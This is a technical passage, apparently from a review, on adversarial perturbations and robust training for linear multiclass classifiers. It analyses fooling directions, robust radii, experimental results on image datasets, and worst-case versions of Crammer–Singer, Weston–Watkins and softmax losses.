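Distinct weight vectors of equal length always satisfy this condition, because w_l·w_q is then ||w_l||₂² times the cosine of the angle between them, and that cosine is less than 1. The condition also holds if w_l is longer than all the others, or if it makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with each of them. A class can fail the condition if its weight vector is short and another class has a long one in a similar direction. In the example, classes 2 and 3 satisfy the condition, and only class 1, which has the shortest vector, fails it.

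Crammer–Singer weight vectors sum to zero, so when the attacker moves along w_l, the average gain of class l's rivals is negative. This helps, but not enough, because the attacker has to beat the best rival. In the example, the rivals of class 1 have gains of 3 and −5, which average −1, but class 1 gains only 2, less than the first rival.

For other linear machines, the formula may not even give a direction. For example, shifting all the weight vectors by (−1, −1) changes no label but turns w₁ into (0, 0). A reliable rule has to use the differences w_l − w_q, which such a shift does not affect.

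Grivas and colleagues faced the same question when they searched language models for words that can never get the highest score. Their fast test first tries the word's weight vector as an input, which they found to be a good starting point. If another class scores higher there, the test reflects the point across the boundary between the two classes and tries again. For class 1, the test starts at w₁ = (1, 1), and one reflection across the boundary with class 2 gives (0.2, 1.4), where the scores are 1.6, 0.6 and −2.2. A perturbation in that direction favours class 1, although it is not the most efficient one.

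### The direction that favours a class most

To favour class l as strongly as possible, the attacker wants the unit vector r that makes the smallest of the K − 1 gains over rivals,

(w_l − w_q)·r for q ≠ l,

as large as possible. The answer comes from the convex hull of the differences w_l − w_q. Let v be the shortest vector in this hull. If v is not zero, the best direction is v / ||v||₂, and class l then gains at least ||v||₂ over every rival per unit of length.

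The proof has two halves. The first uses a test that Philip Wolfe published in the 1970s, which De Loera, Haddock and Rademacher (2017), in *The minimum Euclidean-norm point in a convex polytope*, state as follows: a point v of the hull is the shortest exactly when v·p ≥ ||v||₂² for each of the points p that generate the hull. Here those points are the differences w_l − w_q. Dividing by ||v||₂ gives

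(w_l − w_q)·v / ||v||₂ ≥ ||v||₂ for every rival q.

For the second half, let r be any other unit vector. Since v is a weighted average of the differences, v·r is the same weighted average of the gains over the rivals. The smallest gain is at most this average, which is at most ||v||₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So no unit vector gives a gain of more than ||v||₂ over every rival.

The vector v runs from the nearest point in the convex hull of the other weight vectors to w_l, so its length is the distance from w_l to that hull. If w_l lies inside the hull, this distance is zero and no direction raises the score of class l strictly more than every other class's score, which agrees with the corner condition.

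For class 1, the two differences are w₁ − w₂ = (−2, 1) and w₁ − w₃ = (5, 2). The points on the segment between them have the form

(−2 + 7λ, 1 + λ), with λ between 0 and 1.

The squared length is smallest when 7(−2 + 7λ) + (1 + λ) = 0, so λ = 0.26 and v = (−0.18, 1.26). The best direction is (−1, 7)/√50. Per unit of length, class 1 gains 9/√50 ≈ 1.273 over both class 2 and class 3.

The input (1, −2) has scores −1, 3 and −2 for classes 1, 2 and 3. Class 1 trails class 2 by 4 points, so their scores become equal at a perturbation size of 4/1.273 ≈ 3.14. Classes 2 and 3 gain equally in this direction, so class 3 never overtakes class 2. Moving the same input along w₁ would never change its label, because class 2 gains most in that direction.

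The following table gives the smallest gain over any rival, per unit of length, for all three classes.

| Class to favour | Along its own weight vector | Along the best direction | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.707 | 1.273 | (−1, 7)/√50 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 2.236 | (2, −1)/√5 |
| 3 | 5.336 | 5.385 | (−5, −2)/√29 |

For classes 2 and 3, the class's weight vector is a good approximation to the best direction. The shortest vector in each class's hull is the difference between its weight vector and w₁, so the best direction is perpendicular to the boundary with class 1. The other rival's score falls behind faster than class 1's, so it does not affect the choice.

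The same calculation appears in optimisation problems where one step should improve several goals at once. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) cites a 2012 result by Désidéri that such a step exists if no weighted average of the goals' gradients is zero, and that the shortest vector in the gradients' convex hull provides it. In the attack, the goals are the K − 1 score differences between class l and its rivals. Their gradients are the constant vectors w_l − w_q, so a direction that works at one input works at every input.

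Finding the shortest vector is a small convex problem. De Loera and colleagues proved that Wolfe's exact method can take exponentially many steps in the worst case, but with ten classes there are only nine vectors to combine. *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy* (2024) describes linear programming as a simpler way to find a shared direction. For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations, maximising the smallest gain is a linear program. The best ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 for class 1 is (−1/7, 1), which gains 9/7 ≈ 1.286 over both rivals.

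### The best direction for a given data set

The direction with the largest guaranteed gain does not use the inputs, and an attacker who has them can do better. Let m_k be the largest amount by which class l trails class k on any input. The smallest perturbation that brings class l level with or above every rival on every input solves

minimise ||r||₂ subject to (w_l − w_k)·r ≥ m_k for every k ≠ l.

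This problem has only K − 1 conditions, however many inputs there are. If all the m_k are equal and positive, the solution points along v. Otherwise, it counters the rival classes with larger leads more strongly.

Consider five inputs to the three-class machine:

| Input | Scores | Label | ℓ2 robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 3, −4 | 2 | 0.89 |
| (1, −2) | −1, 3, −2 | 2 | 0.71 |
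| (−1, 0) | −1, −3, 4 | 3 | 0.93 |
| (−1, −1) | −2, −3, 5 | 3 | 1.13 |

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each input can relabel all five with perturbations no longer than 1.14. A single perturbation applied to every input can relabel at most four of the five (80%), because the smallest class, class 1, has one input. Here m₂ = 4 and m₃ = 7, and the shortest perturbation that relabels four inputs is about (−0.11, 3.78), with a length of 3.78. If (0, 1) were not in the data, class 1 would have no inputs and this perturbation would relabel all four that remain.

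A direction with a high ceiling can be a poor choice for a small perturbation. These are the fooling rates in three fixed directions:

| Direction | Favoured class | Size 1.1 | Size 1.5 | Size 4 | Size 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, −2)/√29, best for class 3 | 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| w₁/√2 | 2 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| (−1, 7)/√50, best for class 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

A perturbation favouring class 3 relabels all the inputs of the other two classes by size 1.02, so increasing it further fools no more of them. One favouring class 1 relabels no inputs until size 1.57, because class 1 has a short weight vector close to the hull of the others and its score overtakes theirs slowly. Choosing the smallest class, as Su and colleagues recommend, is right only when the attacker can use a large perturbation. For a small one, how fast the favoured class's score gains on the others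 and how many inputs lie close enough to its region matter more.

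## Is a multiclass machine easier to fool than a two-class one?

More classes give an attacker more boundaries to aim at and a higher maximum fooling rate, but whether they make a machine easier to fool depends on the comparison. If someone adds a class to a trained linear machine without changing the other weights, geometry determines the effect. If they train a two-class machine and a ten-class machine separately, all the weights differ, and the answer depends largely on the data.

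A new class adds one more condition to every existing region, so each region shrinks or stays the same. An input's robust radius is the distance to its nearest pairwise boundary, and adding another boundary cannot increase that distance. The machine is therefore at least as easy to fool as before on any input that keeps its label.

Adding a class can make the machine harder to fool on inputs that receive the new label. Suppose two classes on a line have scores −x and x, which tie at 0, and we add a third class that always scores 1. The third class wins between −1 and 1. The input x = 3 keeps its label, but its robust radius falls from 3 to 2. The input x = 0.1 gets the new label, and its radius rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If most inputs lie near 0, adding the class raises the average radius.

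Comparing margins partly answers the question for separately trained machines. Suppose a ten-class machine labels all its training images of 4s and 9s correctly. Its boundary between these two classes then separates those images. A two-class machine trained on the same images, with C large enough to rule out training errors, finds the separating hyperplane with the largest ℓ2 margin. The smallest robust radius among these images is therefore no larger in the ten-class machine than in the two-class one. This argument does not cover average radii or radii on new images, which experiments usually measure.

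### The measured distances

Su and colleagues tested linear machines on two image collections. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, each stored as 3,072 numbers. For each collection, they trained one machine on two classes and another on all ten, then used the distance formulas to compute the smallest ℓ2 perturbations.

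| Data | Classes | Average length of an image | Average smallest perturbation | Perturbation as a share of image length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 and 1 | 8.79 | 1.74 | 19.8% |
| MNIST | all ten digits | 9.30 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | dog and truck | 30.45 | 0.13 | 0.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | all ten classes | 29.97 | 0.07 | 0.23% |

The ten-class machine was easier to fool than the two-class one on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average perturbation needed to fool it was 8.7 times smaller on MNIST and about half as large on CIFAR-10. The choice of images mattered at least as much as the number of classes, since the two-class machine for dogs and trucks was easier to fool than the ten-class machine for digits.

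Su and colleagues also added a single universal perturbation to every image. On MNIST, the fooling rate was about 53.66% for two classes with a perturbation of size 3, and 90.48% for ten classes with one of size 1. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of size 0.5, the rate was 52.93% for two classes and 89.60% for ten.

These rates are weak evidence of which machine is easier to fool, because all four are close to the lowest values their ceilings could have. The ceiling is at least 50% with two classes and at least 90% with ten. On the 2,115 test images of zeros and ones, 53.66% is 1,135 images, exactly the number of ones in the MNIST test set, so the perturbation had almost certainly reached its ceiling by turning every "1" into a "0". The rate of 90.48% implies that the ten-class machine had labelled at most 9.52% of the images "5", the class the attack favoured. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class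 attack stopped just short of its ceiling.

Both machines are useless by then, even though their fooling rates differ by 37 percentage points. The two-class machine labels about 46% of the MNIST images correctly, the same as if it labelled every image a zero. The ten-class machine labels about 9% correctly.

The sizes of the perturbations are more informative. On MNIST, the ten-class machine came close to its ceiling with a perturbation a third as long as the one used on the two-class machine. This difference is much smaller than the 8.7-fold one for individual images, probably because the best direction varies between images when there are ten classes. Using a single direction for every image therefore increases the size needed by more than it does with two classes. The threefold difference is only a rough estimate, because Su and colleagues do not give the smallest sizes that reach each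 ceiling. On CIFAR-10, both attacks were near their ceilings at the same size, so the results can't show whether one needed a smaller perturbation.

### Were the tasks comparable?

The two-class machine separated 0s from 1s, which look very different. In the ten-class examples that Su and colleagues show, the smallest perturbation caused the 0 to be classified as a 5 and the 1 as a 2. The two-class machine had no 5s or 2s, so the attacker had to change each image much more. The same problem affects the photographs. In the ten-class examples, every animal was misclassified as another animal and every vehicle as another vehicle, which Su and colleagues attribute to the attack choosing the most similar class. In the two-class task, a dog could only be misclassified as a truck. Two-class machines for 4s and 9s, or for cats and dogs, would make a fairer comparison.

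The training sets also differed. The machine for dogs and trucks learned from 3,891 photographs, or about 1,950 per class, while the ten-class machine learned from 5,000, or about 500 per class. Some of the difference in robustness on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from the ten-class machine having about a quarter as many examples of each class.

Su and colleagues also used different programs, LIBSVM for two classes and LIBLINEAR for ten. LIBLINEAR can train either one-versus-rest or Crammer–Singer machines, and they do not say which they used. Their formulas are for a Crammer–Singer machine, but it is unclear whether they attacked one in their experiments.

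Finally, the reported results don't include accuracy on unperturbed images. A large robust radius is only useful if the machine also labels accurately, since a machine that gives every input the same label has an infinite radius. The averages may also include images that the machine had already mislabelled, which are usually more common in ten-class tasks than in two-class ones.

Measuring the distances again on the ten-class machine, but ignoring all scores except those for 0 and 1, would remove several of these problems. The weights would stay the same, so any increase in the distances would come from ignoring the other eight classes.

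### Why might the boundaries be closer?

Su and colleagues attribute their results to the closeness of the boundaries in multiclass tasks. For a linear machine, this only restates the measurement, because the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label is the distance to the nearest boundary. They also speculate that adversarial perturbations exist because classifiers are not flexible enough for the difficulty of their tasks. Neither explanation separates the effect of having more competing classes from the effect of those classes being more alike.

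Similarity alone can force the boundaries to be close. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a two-class example in which the average robust radius of any error-free linear classifier is at most half the distance between the class averages. The reason is short. Let the two classes have equally many inputs and averages μ₁ and μ₂, and let u be the unit normal to the boundary. If the machine labels everything correctly, the average distance to the boundary is u·μ₁ + c for class 1 and −(u·μ₂ + c) for class 2, where c is a constant. The average over both classes is

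½ u·(μ₁ − μ₂) ≤ ½ ||μ₁ − μ₂||₂.

The bound also applies to any two equally large classes in a K-class machine that makes no errors, because an input's robust radius can't exceed its distance from any of its pairwise boundaries. If the average 4 and the average 9 are close together, 4s and 9s must have small radii on average, however the machine is trained. A ten-class task includes all 45 pairs of digits, whereas Su and colleagues chose a single easy pair for their two-class task.

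The number of rival classes also matters, but its effect depends on how much the sets of inputs that can be pushed into each rival overlap. Suppose that, for each of nine rivals, an attacker can push 10% of a class's images into that rival with a perturbation of limited size. If it is the same 10% every time, the attacker can relabel only 10% of the class. If the nine sets of images are independent, the attacker can relabel 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If the sets do not overlap, the attacker can relabel 90%.

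### Ten classes and their 45 pairs

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* has a design better suited to the question. The researchers used FashionMNIST, which contains 784-pixel greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. They trained models on all ten classes and separate models on each of the 45 pairs of classes, choosing the settings that gave the best accuracy on unperturbed validation images.

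They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker perturbs them within a size limit. Unlike the fooling rate, it depends on the true labels.

The study's main question was whether kernel machines withstand attacks better than neural networks. The table compares a ten-class support vector machine with LeNet, a small neural network for images. The support vector machine uses a Laplacian kernel, a measure of similarity that decreases as the distance between two images grows. The attacker could change the brightness of every pixel by up to the stated limit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

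| ℓ∞ limit | Kernel machine | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.01% | 90.54% |
| 4/255 | 82.18% | 55.67% |
| 8/255 | 69.11% | 26.88% |
| 12/255 | 55.21% | 8.95% |
| 20/255 | 34.76% | 0.18% |

The two models are almost equally accurate without an attack, so clean accuracy does not explain the gap. The kernel also matters. With a Gaussian kernel, the support vector machine's accuracy was only 8.29% at a perturbation size of 20/255. The attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, so these figures may be too high. Under a black-box attack of the same size, the Laplacian machine's accuracy was 66.61%, nearly double its accuracy under the white-box attack.

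For the 45 pairs, the study reports the accuracy gap between two models on the same pair, not either model's accuracy, so these results can't be compared directly with the ten-class figures. One gap does give a lower bound. On T-shirts against bags at 20/255, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel scored 70.3 percentage points more than a fully connected neural network, so its accuracy was at least 70.3%. On all ten classes, the same method kept 72.30% at the smaller limit of 8/255, and a larger limit should only lower that figure. The ranges allowed by these two bounds overlap, so they don't show that the pair was safer. The researchers also singled out this pair as a striking case, and T-shirts and bags are easy to tell apart, so it may not be typical of the 45.

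The ten-class support vector machine allows a more general calculation because it uses one-versus-one voting. Nine of its 45 pair machines involve the right class. If the right class wins all nine votes, no other class can have more than eight, so an attacker has to make the right class lose at least one vote. At a limit of 20/255, the Laplacian machine failed on 65.24% of the test images, which are split equally among the classes. The average failure rate of its pair machines under the same limit must therefore be at least 65.24/9, or about 7.2%.

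The true average could be much higher, because one image may lose several votes and a lost vote need not change the label. But by this calculation, pair machines with an average robust accuracy of almost 93% could make up a ten-class machine with 35%. Even with complete figures for the pairs, a direct comparison would favour them, because a machine that always gives the same answer scores 50% on two balanced classes and 10% on ten.

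FashionMNIST, KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (another set of handwritten digits) all have ten classes and 784 pixels per image, so the number of classes cannot explain differences in robustness between them. At 20/255, kernel ridge regression with a Laplacian kernel, which minimises squared errors instead of the hinge loss, kept 30.35% on FashionMNIST, 69.53% on KMNIST and 89.59% on QMNIST.

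### Random noise

Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to change a label, and the number of classes has little effect on how much larger. Suppose an input moves in a random direction v of length 1. Class y's lead over class k changes by (w_y − w_k)·v per unit of distance, which is the length of w_y − w_k times the cosine of the angle between w_y − w_k and v. In d dimensions, this cosine is typically around 1/√d in absolute value. The input therefore has to move about √d times as far as it would in the best direction, or about 28 times as far for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10.

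Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a precise version for linear machines with K classes. With a probability of more than 1 − 2(K + 1)δ, the distance to another label in a random direction, forwards or backwards, is at least

√d · (robust radius) / √(1 + 2√ln(1/δ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The number of classes affects the bound only through the probability that it holds. A random direction could point towards any of the K − 1 other classes, so the proof adds up the probabilities of each. Keeping the overall probability at 90% as K grows requires a smaller δ, which slowly lowers the bound. For 784 pixels, the noise must be at least 7.7 times the robust radius with two classes, 6.9 times with ten and 5.4 times with 1,000.

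There is also a proven upper bound, but it is very loose for a single random direction, because that direction may run almost parallel to the nearest boundary. Extra classes do not weaken this bound, since they can only reduce the perturbation needed to change the label.

The average distances that Su and colleagues measured, multiplied by 28, give noise of about 5.6 for the ten-class MNIST machine, or 60% of the length of an average image. For the machine that separates zeros from ones, the result is about 49, which is more than five times the length of an average image and would hide the digit.

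Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls from √d to about √(d/m), so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions can find a perturbation only ten times the minimum. They tested this prediction on neural networks, using 1,000 images for each. With m at 1% of d, the measured sizes averaged 1.05 times the prediction for a ten-class digit network and 1.04 times for two networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The relation between random and worst-case perturbations was therefore about the same with 10 classes as with 1,000.

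### One-versus-rest or Crammer–Singer?

Neither set of experiments compares the robustness of these two training methods. Su and colleagues tested one ten-class linear machine per collection, and the kernel study built its ten-class support vector machines by voting. The difference can be large, as the three examples on a line show. The middle class there had a robust radius of 0 after one-versus-rest training and 1 after joint training, but those examples were an especially bad case for one-versus-rest.

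There is a theoretical reason to expect some advantage for Crammer–Singer machines against ℓ2 perturbations. For any K weight vectors that sum to zero,

Σ_{i<j} ||w_i − w_j||₂² = K · Σ_k ||w_k||₂².

Crammer–Singer training keeps the right-hand side small, so it also limits the lengths of the pairwise normals, which are the denominators in the distance formula.

Suppose a hyperplane separates each class from the rest, and C is large enough to rule out training errors. The one-versus-rest machine then has a lead of at least 2 on every training example. Halving its weights and b_k leaves a lead of at least 1, which satisfies the Crammer–Singer conditions. So if the b_k in the Crammer–Singer machine are also unrestricted, the total squared length of its pairwise normals is no greater than that of the halved one-versus-rest machine.

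This favours Crammer–Singer on a total over all pairs of classes, but a robust radius depends on one pair and on the actual lead, which may be well above the required minimum. A particular class could therefore still be safer after one-versus-rest training. Testing this directly on linear machines would take little computation, since their radii have an exact formula. One could train both machines on the same images, tune C separately for each, and compare the radii of test images that both label correctly.

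## How can training push the competing boundaries away?

An input's robust radius is the smallest ratio L_k / D_k over all rival classes k, where L_k is the lead of the input's class y over k and D_k is the dual norm of w_y − w_k. Ordinary Crammer–Singer training sets the same target lead of at least 1 over every rival, regardless of D_k. To withstand perturbations of size ε, training can instead set a larger target for rivals with larger D_k, because a perturbation of that size can reduce the lead over them more.

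### The worst-case Crammer–Singer loss

For a training example x of class y, the ordinary loss is max(0, 1 − L_k), where k is the strongest rival. A perturbation of size ε can reduce L_k by up to εD_k. Only one rival sets the loss at a time, so the attacker can find the best perturbation against each rival separately and use whichever gives the highest loss. Hence

worst-case loss = max(0, largest value of 1 − L_k + εD_k over all rivals k).

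This formula is exact because some perturbation attains each dual norm. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) derive it for perturbations of the features that enter the last layer of a neural network in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) uses the same correction for ℓ∞ attacks, adding ε times the ℓ1 norm of w_k − w_y to each rival's score.

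The loss is also convex in the weights, so training remains a convex problem. Each lead is linear in the weights and each norm is convex, so every term is convex, and so is the largest of them.

If the worst-case loss on an example is below 1, every L_k exceeds εD_k, so the example has the right label and a robust radius above ε. If the loss is 1 or more, either the label is wrong or a perturbation of size ε can make a rival class's score equal the correct class's. The average worst-case loss on the training set is therefore at least the share of examples that the attacker can get mislabelled.

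In the three-class machine with w₁ = (1, 1), w₂ = (3, 0) and w₃ = (−4, −1), a class 1 training example at (0, 1) would have scores of 1, 0 and −1, so class 1 would lead class 2 by 1 and class 3 by 2. For ℓ2 perturbations, the dual norms of w₁ − w₂ and w₁ − w₃ are √5 ≈ 2.24 and √29 ≈ 5.39.

| ε | 1 − L + εD for class 2 | 1 − L + εD for class 3 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
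| 0.3 | 0.671 | 0.616 | 0.671 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 1.693 | 1.693 |

The class that determines the loss changes from class 2 at ε = 0.3 to class 3 at ε = 0.5, because the attacker can reduce the lead over class 3 more than twice as fast as the lead over class 2. The loss rises above 1 at ε = 2/√29 ≈ 0.37, which is the robust radius of the example.

### Losses that add terms

The Weston–Watkins loss adds the shortfalls against all rival classes, and one perturbation need not be the worst for all of them. In the example, the attacker raises class 2's score relative to class 1 fastest by moving along w₂ − w₁ = (2, −1), and class 3's by moving along w₃ − w₁ = (−5, −2). These directions are more than 90 degrees apart, so a step along either one lowers the other rival's score relative to class 1. The attacker cannot apply both perturbations at once, so adding the two separate worst cases gives only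 an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The softmax loss, ln Σ_k exp(s_k − s_y), has the same difficulty because every class contributes to the sum. Shen and colleagues obtain a convex upper bound by adding εD_k to the score of each competing class. The table compares the losses on the same example with ε = 0.3.

| Loss | Without a perturbation | True worst case | Worst cases taken separately |
|---|---|---|---|
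| Crammer–Singer | 0 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Weston–Watkins | 0 | 0.671 | 1.286 |
| Softmax | 0.408 | 0.654 | 0.876 |
| One-versus-rest (hinge) | 1 | 1.900 | 3.561 |

An exact formula for the Weston–Watkins loss does exist. A sum of positive parts equals the largest total over any set of terms, so the attacker can try every set S of rivals:

worst-case loss = max(0, largest value of Σ_{k in S} (1 − L_k) + ε · dual norm of Σ_{k in S} (w_k − w_y)).

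This is convex too, but the number of sets doubles with every extra class. With ten classes, each example has 511 non-empty sets, which is manageable, but with 1,000 classes the formula is unusable. The Crammer–Singer loss needs only one term per rival.

### Robust one-versus-rest training

For two classes, the worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε · dual norm of w). *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) uses the ℓ2 version, with a separate ε for each training example so training can account for some measurements being noisier than others. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) extends robust training to several classes with a separate problem for each class.

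Separate problems demand more than the highest-score rule requires. Write ||·|| for the dual norm. If every one-versus-rest machine has zero worst-case loss on an example of class y, then s_y is at least 1 + ε||w_y|| and every rival's score is at most −1 − ε||w_k||. The lead over class k is therefore at least

2 + ε(||w_y|| + ||w_k||).

An attack of size ε can reduce class y's lead over class k by at most ε||w_y − w_k||, which is never more than ε(||w_y|| + ||w_k||) by the triangle inequality. The second bound allows for lowering the score of class y and raising the score of class k, each as fast as possible. One perturbation can do both if the weight vectors point in opposite directions, as in a two-class machine with w₂ = −w₁, and the two bounds are then equal.

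In the three-class machine, w₂ and w₃ point in nearly opposite directions, and the ℓ2 values are 7.12 for the sum and 7.07 for the difference. But w₁ and w₂ point in similar directions, and the sum is 4.41, nearly twice the true value of 2.24. Adding the same vector to every weight vector moves no boundary, but the sums grow without limit as that vector gets longer. Robust one-versus-rest training therefore reduces changes that all the scores share, even though such changes cannot alter a label.

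### What robustness can cost

Robust training can lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs when ε is large compared with the gaps between classes. In the earlier example, the three training examples lie on a line, with the left class at −2, the middle class at 0 and the right class at 2. Ordinary Crammer–Singer training with numbers b_k puts the boundaries at −1 and 1, so every example has a robust radius of 1.

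For any ε below 1, minimising the worst-case loss with a large C leaves these boundaries in place, because they are already halfway between neighbouring examples and moving one away from an example would bring it closer to another. The minimisation only multiplies the weights by 1/(1 − ε), so that the leads are still at least 1 after an attack.

With ε = 1.2, no machine can protect all three examples, because neighbouring ones are only 2 apart. Training then gives

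s_left = −0.625x + 0.5, s_middle = 0, s_right = 0.625x + 0.5.

The machine now never assigns the middle class, so it mislabels that class's example even without an attack. The outer examples have a robust radius of 2 instead of 1. Accuracy without an attack falls from three out of three to two out of three, but under attacks of size 1.2 it rises from none to two out of three. The choice of ε determines which of these outcomes training produces, and an engineer who expects few attacks would prefer the ordinary machine.

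### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

The penalty on ||w||₂ in an ordinary support vector machine already gives some protection. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, identify a case in which the penalty and the protection are exactly equivalent. They consider two classes and an adversary who may move all the training examples, as long as the sizes of the moves add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the classes, minimising the worst-case sum of hinge losses is the same problem as

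minimise c · (dual norm of w) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

For any w and b, at least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary and already has a positive loss. The adversary can apply all of c to that example and raise its loss by c times the dual norm of w. Splitting c among several examples cannot raise the total loss by more.

The argument fails for separable data. If every example has a score well beyond 1 on the correct side, the adversary must use up part of c before causing any loss, so the penalised problem gives only an upper bound. The norm in the formula is unsquared, but Xu and colleagues point out that the usual squared penalty gives an equivalent problem with an adjusted constant.

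The shared limit on the moves matters most for adversarial perturbations. With 1,000 training examples and c = 1, the adversary can move one example by 1 or all of them by 0.001. Allowing every example to move by 0.1 would require c = 100. Xu and colleagues warn that replacing the shared limit with a separate limit of c for each of m examples can raise the penalty coefficient to mc, which they consider far too conservative for ordinary noise. But separate limits are the right model for an attacker who can perturb every input. An ordinary penalty therefore does not guarantee any particular robust radius.

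The two approaches can behave similarly in practice. In an experiment in *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), the researchers removed the penalty from a two-class machine and trained it against uncertain inputs instead. As they increased the uncertainty, the test accuracy and the optimal value of the training problem changed much as they do in an ordinary machine when C decreases.

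For a Crammer–Singer machine, the same reasoning gives a bound in terms of pairs of classes. Moving an example by δ raises its loss by at most δ times the largest pairwise dual norm, so

worst-case total loss ≤ ordinary total loss + c · (largest dual norm of w_i − w_j over all pairs).

The two sides of the bound are equal if some example with a positive loss belongs to one of the two classes whose weight vectors are farthest apart and has the other as its strongest rival. With two classes, one mislabelled example is enough, but with more classes that example may involve a different pair. The bound suggests penalising the longest difference between weight vectors, which is not quite what Crammer–Singer training does.

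### The penalty acts on every pair

Because Crammer–Singer weight vectors sum to zero, their penalty, ½ Σ_k ||w_k||₂², equals 1/(2K) times the sum of the squared lengths of all the pairwise normals. In the three-class machine, that is (5 + 29 + 50)/6 = 14. Squaring the lengths penalizes long normals more heavily, but minimizing the penalty may still leave one normal very long if that makes several others shorter.

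*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) instead limits the norm of every pairwise difference w_i − w_j, for softmax and several multiclass hinge losses, to protect training against wrong labels. If a label changes from class i to class j, the effect on the loss depends on the gap between the two classes' scores, which this limit controls. The limit also caps how fast an attacker can change one class's lead over another, although the size of the lead matters too.

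Hao, Nie and Wang (2023), in *Multi-class Support Vector Machine with Maximizing Minimum Margin*, propose a penalty that concentrates on the longest normals. They minimise

Σᵢ Σ_{k≠y} max(0, 1 − L_k) + λ Σ_{i<j} ||w_i − w_j||₂^p,

where the first sum runs over the training examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They add a tiny extra penalty to make the solution unique. With p = 2, this is essentially the Weston–Watkins machine. Raising p shifts the weight towards the longest normal. In the three-class machine, the pair of classes 2 and 3 contributes 60% of the penalty at p = 2, 74% at p = 4 and 90% at p = 8. On separable data, Hao and colleagues prove that letting p grow without limit maximises the smallest value of 1/||w_i − w_j||₂, which they define as the margin between two classes (up to a factor of 2).

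This margin is only a lower bound on the distance from the training examples to a boundary, because it is calculated for a lead of exactly 1 and the actual lead may be much larger. In the example on the line, the ordinary Crammer–Singer scores were −x − 1, 0 and x − 1. The two outer classes have the longest normal between them, with length 2, and therefore the smallest margin, 0.5. But each outer example leads the opposite outer class by 4, so its distance from that boundary is 2. The penalty is therefore largest for the pair that is least likely to be confused. The worst-case loss avoids this problem because it compares each norm with the actual lead.

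Hao and colleagues tested linear machines on eight data sets, including spoken letters (ISOLET), handwritten digits (USPS) and faces (ORL). The table gives the average test accuracy over ten runs.

| Data set | One-versus-rest | Crammer–Singer | One-versus-one voting | Minimum-margin machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell | 81.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| ISOLET | 86.6% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
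| HHAR | 84.5% | 93.1% | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| USPS | 88.7% | 76.9% | 89.8% | 95.6% |
| ORL | 91.9% | 87.9% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Dermatology | 93.9% | 93.3% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Vehicle | 79.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Glass | 65.6% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 74.4% |

The new machine beat Crammer–Singer by between 2.3 and 18.7 percentage points. This may overstate its advantage, because Hao and colleagues tried 80 combinations of p and λ for their own machine but kept the default settings of the others except where they thought a search necessary. Accuracy was generally best with p around 4. Larger values widened the narrowest margin but narrowed the others, since the boundaries share the same K weight vectors and cannot move independently.

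These are accuracies on unperturbed data. They show that penalizing narrow margins need not reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it makes labels harder to change.

### Adversarially trained linear machines

Adversarial training means minimising the loss on perturbed examples instead of the original ones. For neural networks, one usually has to search for the perturbations during training, but a linear machine can use the exact worst case. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study this for two classes, ℓ∞ perturbations and the logistic loss, which becomes

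ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε||w||₁)).

If some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes even after every allowed perturbation, adversarial training by gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin on the perturbed examples. Ordinary training instead maximizes this margin on the original examples.

One of their data sets has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1. With ε = 1/4, the attacker can reduce the first example's second feature to zero, so it no longer helps protect the example from misclassification.

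| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, 0) |
| Smallest ℓ∞ robust radius | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| Smallest ℓ2 robust radius | 0.559 | 0.5 |

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks increases the radius for those attacks but reduces it for ℓ2 attacks. Both machines label the two examples correctly, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

Gradient descent can converge very slowly, even though the loss is convex and so has no bad local minima. Feng and Paudice prove that after t steps the distance from the final direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and that this rate is exact for the two examples above. The expression is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion. They also prove that, for any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on ε.

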